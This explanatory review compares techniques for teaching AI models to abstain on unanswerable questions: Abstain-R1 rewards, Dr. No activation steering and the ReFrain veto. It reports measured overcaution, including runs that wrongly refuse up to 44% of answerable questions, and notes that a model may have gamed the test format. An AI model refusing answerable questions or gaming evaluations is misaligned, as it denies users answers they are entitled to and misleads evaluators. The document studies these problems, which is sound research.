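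Across 15 trained versions of ten general models, training lowered mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. But it also caused wrongful abstention, which varied widely between random seeds. Four runs of the same recipe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with different seeds, declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions shown with the right image, compared with 2.6% for the original model. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3%, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer can reduce wrongful abstention after training by lowering the logit of the token that begins a refusal. For one Qwen run, this cut wrongful abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

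Some of the labels for same-field images are uncertain. "Is there fluid around the lungs?" can be asked of almost any chest X-ray, so it may still be answerable when another patient's scan is substituted, and the model could not detect the swap. An audit found only 2 doubtful pairs out of 3,000, but two human annotators disagreed on 46 of the 140 replies they judged for same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. The language model that scored the main results also counted too many replies as mirages, so the true mirage rates are probably lower both before and after training.

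### Paying for justified abstentions

Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention directly, and the outcome depends on what the reward pays for. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, worked with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in "I don't know" and an explanation of what was missing. They then used GRPO on mathematical problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these points:

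| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | none possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", wrong or no explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

(Correct formatting earned a further point.) Suppose the model gives a probability $u$ that a question is unanswerable and would be right with probability $a$ if it is answerable. Answering then earns $(1-u)a$ on average, and abstaining earns $ur - (1-u)$, where $r$ is the reward for the abstention. Abstaining pays when

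$$u > \frac{1+a}{1+a+r}$$

With $a = 0.6$, the threshold is 0.62 if the model can explain what is missing and 0.84 if it can't. The explanation therefore helps the user and also makes abstaining worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion.

Under this formula, if a question is certainly answerable, "I don't know" earns −1 while even a wrong guess earns 0. The reward therefore teaches a model to spot defective questions, but not to admit that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Teaching that would require a penalty for wrong answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues propose.

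| Version | Correct abstention | Wrongful abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original, five worked examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on more data | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for wrongful abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
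| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Much of the rise from 9.4% may come from the model learning which reply the test counts as correct, because putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, produced most of the same gain. The gains were smaller on two benchmarks not used in training, with correct abstention rising from 30.0% to 40.1% on Abstain-QA and from 82.3% to 91.4% on SelfAware. Accuracy on Abstain-QA's answerable questions hardly changed.

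In the last row, which covers text, training that rewards only answers leaves a model almost unable to abstain, as it did in the plant experiments with images.

There is less evidence on such rewards for vision-language models. Zhang describes two methods from 2026. SAVOR adds calibration and abstention to a reinforcement-learning reward, and Reliable-V-RL uses a second model to grade each reply against a rubric written for that question. Zhang's comparison of methods on one tuned model includes neither, so it is unclear how many correct answers that model would lose with either method.

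### Steering internal features

Dr. No changes the model's activations while the model reads the prompt, without changing its weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few "features", which are directions in activation space drawn from a large set. Hasanov and colleagues used an existing autoencoder for LLaVA-1.6 and looked for the features associated with abstaining.

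They first built multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, with "Unanswerable" as one option. Some had the wrong photograph, some asked about an absent object or assumed something false, and some lacked the right answer. The researchers kept only the questions that the model handled correctly, so that the activations came from real abstentions and real answers. They then ranked the features by how much more active they were in one group than in the other. The top three features for abstaining, scaled to equal length and added, give a direction $v_A$, and the top three for answering give $v_C$. When a new question arrives, the software changes the activation $h$ to

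$$\tilde h = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g$ runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active, which should limit the effect on ordinary questions.

Each cell in the next table gives correct abstention, then accuracy on answerable questions. The last three rows are the question types of MM-UPD.

| Test | No steering | Abstention prompt | Dr. No |
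|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA (altered images and questions) | 33.2% / 37.5% | 93.8% / 6.1% | 50.3% / 31.5% |
| Right answer missing | 32.3% / 81.1% | 56.1% / 75.7% | 40.9% / 80.4% |
| Unrelated options | 65.3% / 78.8% | 87.2% / 73.8% | 77.4% / 77.9% |
| Mismatched image | 78.1% / 76.3% | 97.1% / 63.0% | 84.6% / 75.1% |

Steering gave moderate gains, with a small tradeoff on MM-UPD and a larger one on UNK-VQA. On the main measure used by Hasanov and colleagues, it improved on the abstention prompt for only one of the three MM-UPD types, although they write that it does so for all three. The measure is the share of question pairs in which the model both answers the answerable version and declines the other. Dr. No scored higher than the prompt on mismatched images (57.6% against 52.3%) but lower on unrelated options (45.5% against 50.5%) and missing answers (30.2% against 37.7%).

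The sparse features may add little. Steering along directions found in the raw activations, without an autoencoder, scored 38.2% on UNK-VQA, compared with 38.7% for Dr. No. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions.

Still, the change in the replies shows that these directions influence LLaVA-1.6's output, which a probe alone could not show. LLaVA-1.6 is a general model, so the result does not show that the same directions persist after specialist fine-tuning. Choosing the layer and strength also required a separate validation set for each benchmark, and a hospital would have to collect one for its own questions.

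### A veto on the finished answer

ReFrain is the most relevant of these trials because Zhang added abstention to an already fine-tuned model and then counted which correct answers it lost. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned with three passes over 677 answerable questions. This light fine-tuning corrected 57 answers on the test set, made 29 correct answers wrong, and lowered correct abstention only from 56.4% to 54.6%.

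The method has three steps. The first is a score. A linear probe, trained on the 677 answerable questions and 677 unanswerable ones, turns $\phi(x)$, the list of logits for the first token of the answer, into a single number,

$$s(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$$

which is low when the question looks unanswerable. The logits come from the same run that produces the answer, so the score adds almost no computing.

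Next comes a threshold $\tau$. Zhang took 2,406 other answerable questions and calculated what share of them the model would answer correctly and then lose to the veto:

$$L(\tau) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} c_i\,\mathbf{1}[s(x_i) < \tau]$$

where $S$ is this set of questions and $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered question $i$ correctly. ReFrain uses the highest threshold, out of the scores seen in training, that keeps $L$ within a chosen budget. For example, if the right answers had scores of −9, −4, 1 and 3, a budget of zero would allow a threshold up to −9, and a budget of one lost answer would allow a threshold up to −4. A budget of 0.5% on the real data permits 12 losses.

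Finally, if the score is below the threshold, the software replaces the answer with the listed "none of the above" (NOTA) option. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. The veto can therefore turn a right answer into an abstention, but it cannot replace one diagnosis with another, so it cannot correct a mistake on an answerable question.

Zhang compared ReFrain with two ways of training the same starting model further. Plain abstention tuning trains it with LoRA on the 1,354 questions, using the NOTA letter as the target for the unanswerable ones. CLIP-UP EmbLoRA also uses LoRA, and gives the model a signal from CLIP about how well the image fits the question and each option. Zhang adapted CLIP-UP because its released code does not support this model. The test had 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones.

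| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Newly learned answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 54.63% | – | – | 57 of 57 |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 57 of 57 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 55 of 57 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | 40 of 57 |
| Plain abstention tuning | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 23 of 57 |
| Same probe, standard threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | 45 of 57 |

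CLIP-UP's accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, but 103 answers changed between right and wrong.

Plain abstention tuning lost 60% of the answers that the earlier fine-tuning had taught (last column), compared with 2% of those the model had known all along. The newly learned answers may have been the borderline ones, and there were only 57 of them. But if the pattern holds, abstention training would tend to undo the gains that the hospital had fine-tuned its specialist model to get.

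ReFrain's advantage over plain tuning partly depends on where Zhang set the threshold. With a 1% budget, the veto reached 82.9% correct abstention and lost 70 answers, while plain tuning reached 87.5% with a net loss of 107. A veto with a slightly higher threshold might come close to plain tuning on both measures, but the published thresholds are too far apart to tell which would do better. ReFrain's clear advantage is that a developer can choose the loss in advance and change it later without retraining. This control is approximate, as the 1% budget led to a 1.24% loss on the test.

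The zero budget comes with a narrow guarantee. Zhang grouped questions by image and set the threshold on 183 groups. A new group can lose a right answer only if its lowest-scoring right answer scores below every right answer in those 183 groups. If the new group comes from the same source, each of the 184 groups is equally likely to hold the lowest score, so the chance of a loss is at most 1 in 184. Across the 416 test groups, the chance of at least one loss could have been as high as 69%, so the zero in the table is partly due to luck. The guarantee does not cover images from a different scanner.

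Replacing the probe with other scores gave worse results. At the 0.5% budget, correct abstention was 59.3% with the probability of the chosen answer and 58.2% with BICR, the confidence probe described in the previous section. BICR predicted well whether the model's answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.90, but recognising that a question has no answer is a different task.

Even light fine-tuning seems to have made correct abstention harder. When Zhang fitted the whole procedure to the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it correctly abstained 67.9% of the time at the zero budget, compared with 61.9% for the tuned model, and 80.6% at the 0.5% budget, compared with 74.1%. The tuned model's logits may separate answerable from unanswerable questions less well. The probe and the fine-tuning also used the same answerable training questions, which could have distorted the scores. Zhang does not claim to know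 the cause.

After fixing the models and thresholds, Zhang ran one more test, on science diagrams, with 912 answerable questions and 816 unanswerable ones.

| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.69% | – | – |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 41.79% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 66.05% | 0 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 33.33% | 7 | 13 |
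| Plain abstention tuning | 70.96% | 4 | 5 |

Plain tuning looks better here than on the main test, with the most abstentions and no net loss of accuracy. ReFrain was weakest when the image did not match the question, which is the most relevant case for a hospital worried about misfiled scans. It caught 33.7% of those cases at the 0.5% budget, compared with 42.4% for CLIP-UP and 49.4% for plain tuning.

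The diagrams were new, but Zhang made the questions unanswerable in the same ways as before, by removing the right option, replacing all the options or swapping the image. As the section on forgetting explained, classifiers can identify the missing-answer questions in MM-UPD from the text alone, so ReFrain's probe may have partly learned how such questions are constructed. The trial also covers only one tuned model from a single training run, on general rather than medical questions. Zhang mentions that part of the gain shrank when the prompt changed, but gives no figures. Because the veto requires a NOTA option, a system that writes free text would have to substitute a fixed refusal.

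### Costs and transfer compared

The figures below come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the gains can be compared only between the two rows that share a starting model.

| Approach and model | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions | On new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Abstention 17% → 71% | Accuracy 67% → 65% | Weaker on exam questions (1% → 42%) |
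| TIDE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mean of four runs | Mirages 45% → 9% | Wrongful abstention 3% → 15% | 9% mirages on fields left out of training |
| Abstain-R1, text-only | Abstention 9% → 68% | Accuracy 49% → 57% | Gains of 9 and 10 points |
| Dr. No, LLaVA-1.6, UNK-VQA | Abstention 33% → 50% | Accuracy 38% → 32% | Features came from other images |
| Plain tuning, tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Abstention 55% → 87% | Accuracy 87% → 85% | Diagrams: 22% → 71% |
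| ReFrain at 0.5%, same model | Abstention 55% → 74% | Accuracy 87% → 87% | Diagrams: 22% → 66% |

Abstain-R1 was 10 points less accurate than the version trained without unanswerable questions. It seems to gain accuracy as well as abstention only because the table compares it with the model before any training. Likewise, the TIDE adapters trained on all four kinds of image beat the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 3 points but trailed the version trained on right images alone by 4. The second comparison is the relevant one for a hospital that already has a specialist model. Zhang's comparison is the only one here that starts from the tuned model, so its losses are the most realistic, even if the tuning was light.

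A veto and further training can also differ in accuracy when their abstention rates are similar. Ahmed and colleagues filtered the original model's answers with SigLIP, an outside model that scores how well an image fits a text. At one setting, the filter let through as many mirages as a trained version of the model (6.0%) and declined slightly fewer good questions. The trained version still got 45.4% of the right-image questions correct, compared with 38.4% for the filtered model, because training had also improved some of the answers. The original model without the filter got 55.2% correct.

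Most of the evidence of transfer comes from tests on new images, fields or question sets with kinds of defect already seen in training. Transfer to unfamiliar defects was uneven in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, where training on wrong images also helped with blank ones but training on blank images hardly helped with wrong ones. It would therefore be safer for a hospital to list the defects in its own inputs, such as cropped scans, misfiled patient records and missing answer options, and include each of them in training than to expect training on one kind to work for the rest.

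The choice of method should also depend on how often those defects occur. On Zhang's main test, plain tuning caught 13.4 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than ReFrain at the 0.5% budget, but it got 1.8 points fewer of the answerable ones right. If a missed abstention and a lost right answer do equal harm, plain tuning does less harm overall when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. In the test, nearly half were. In a clinic where one question in fifty is unanswerable, ReFrain would be the better choice.
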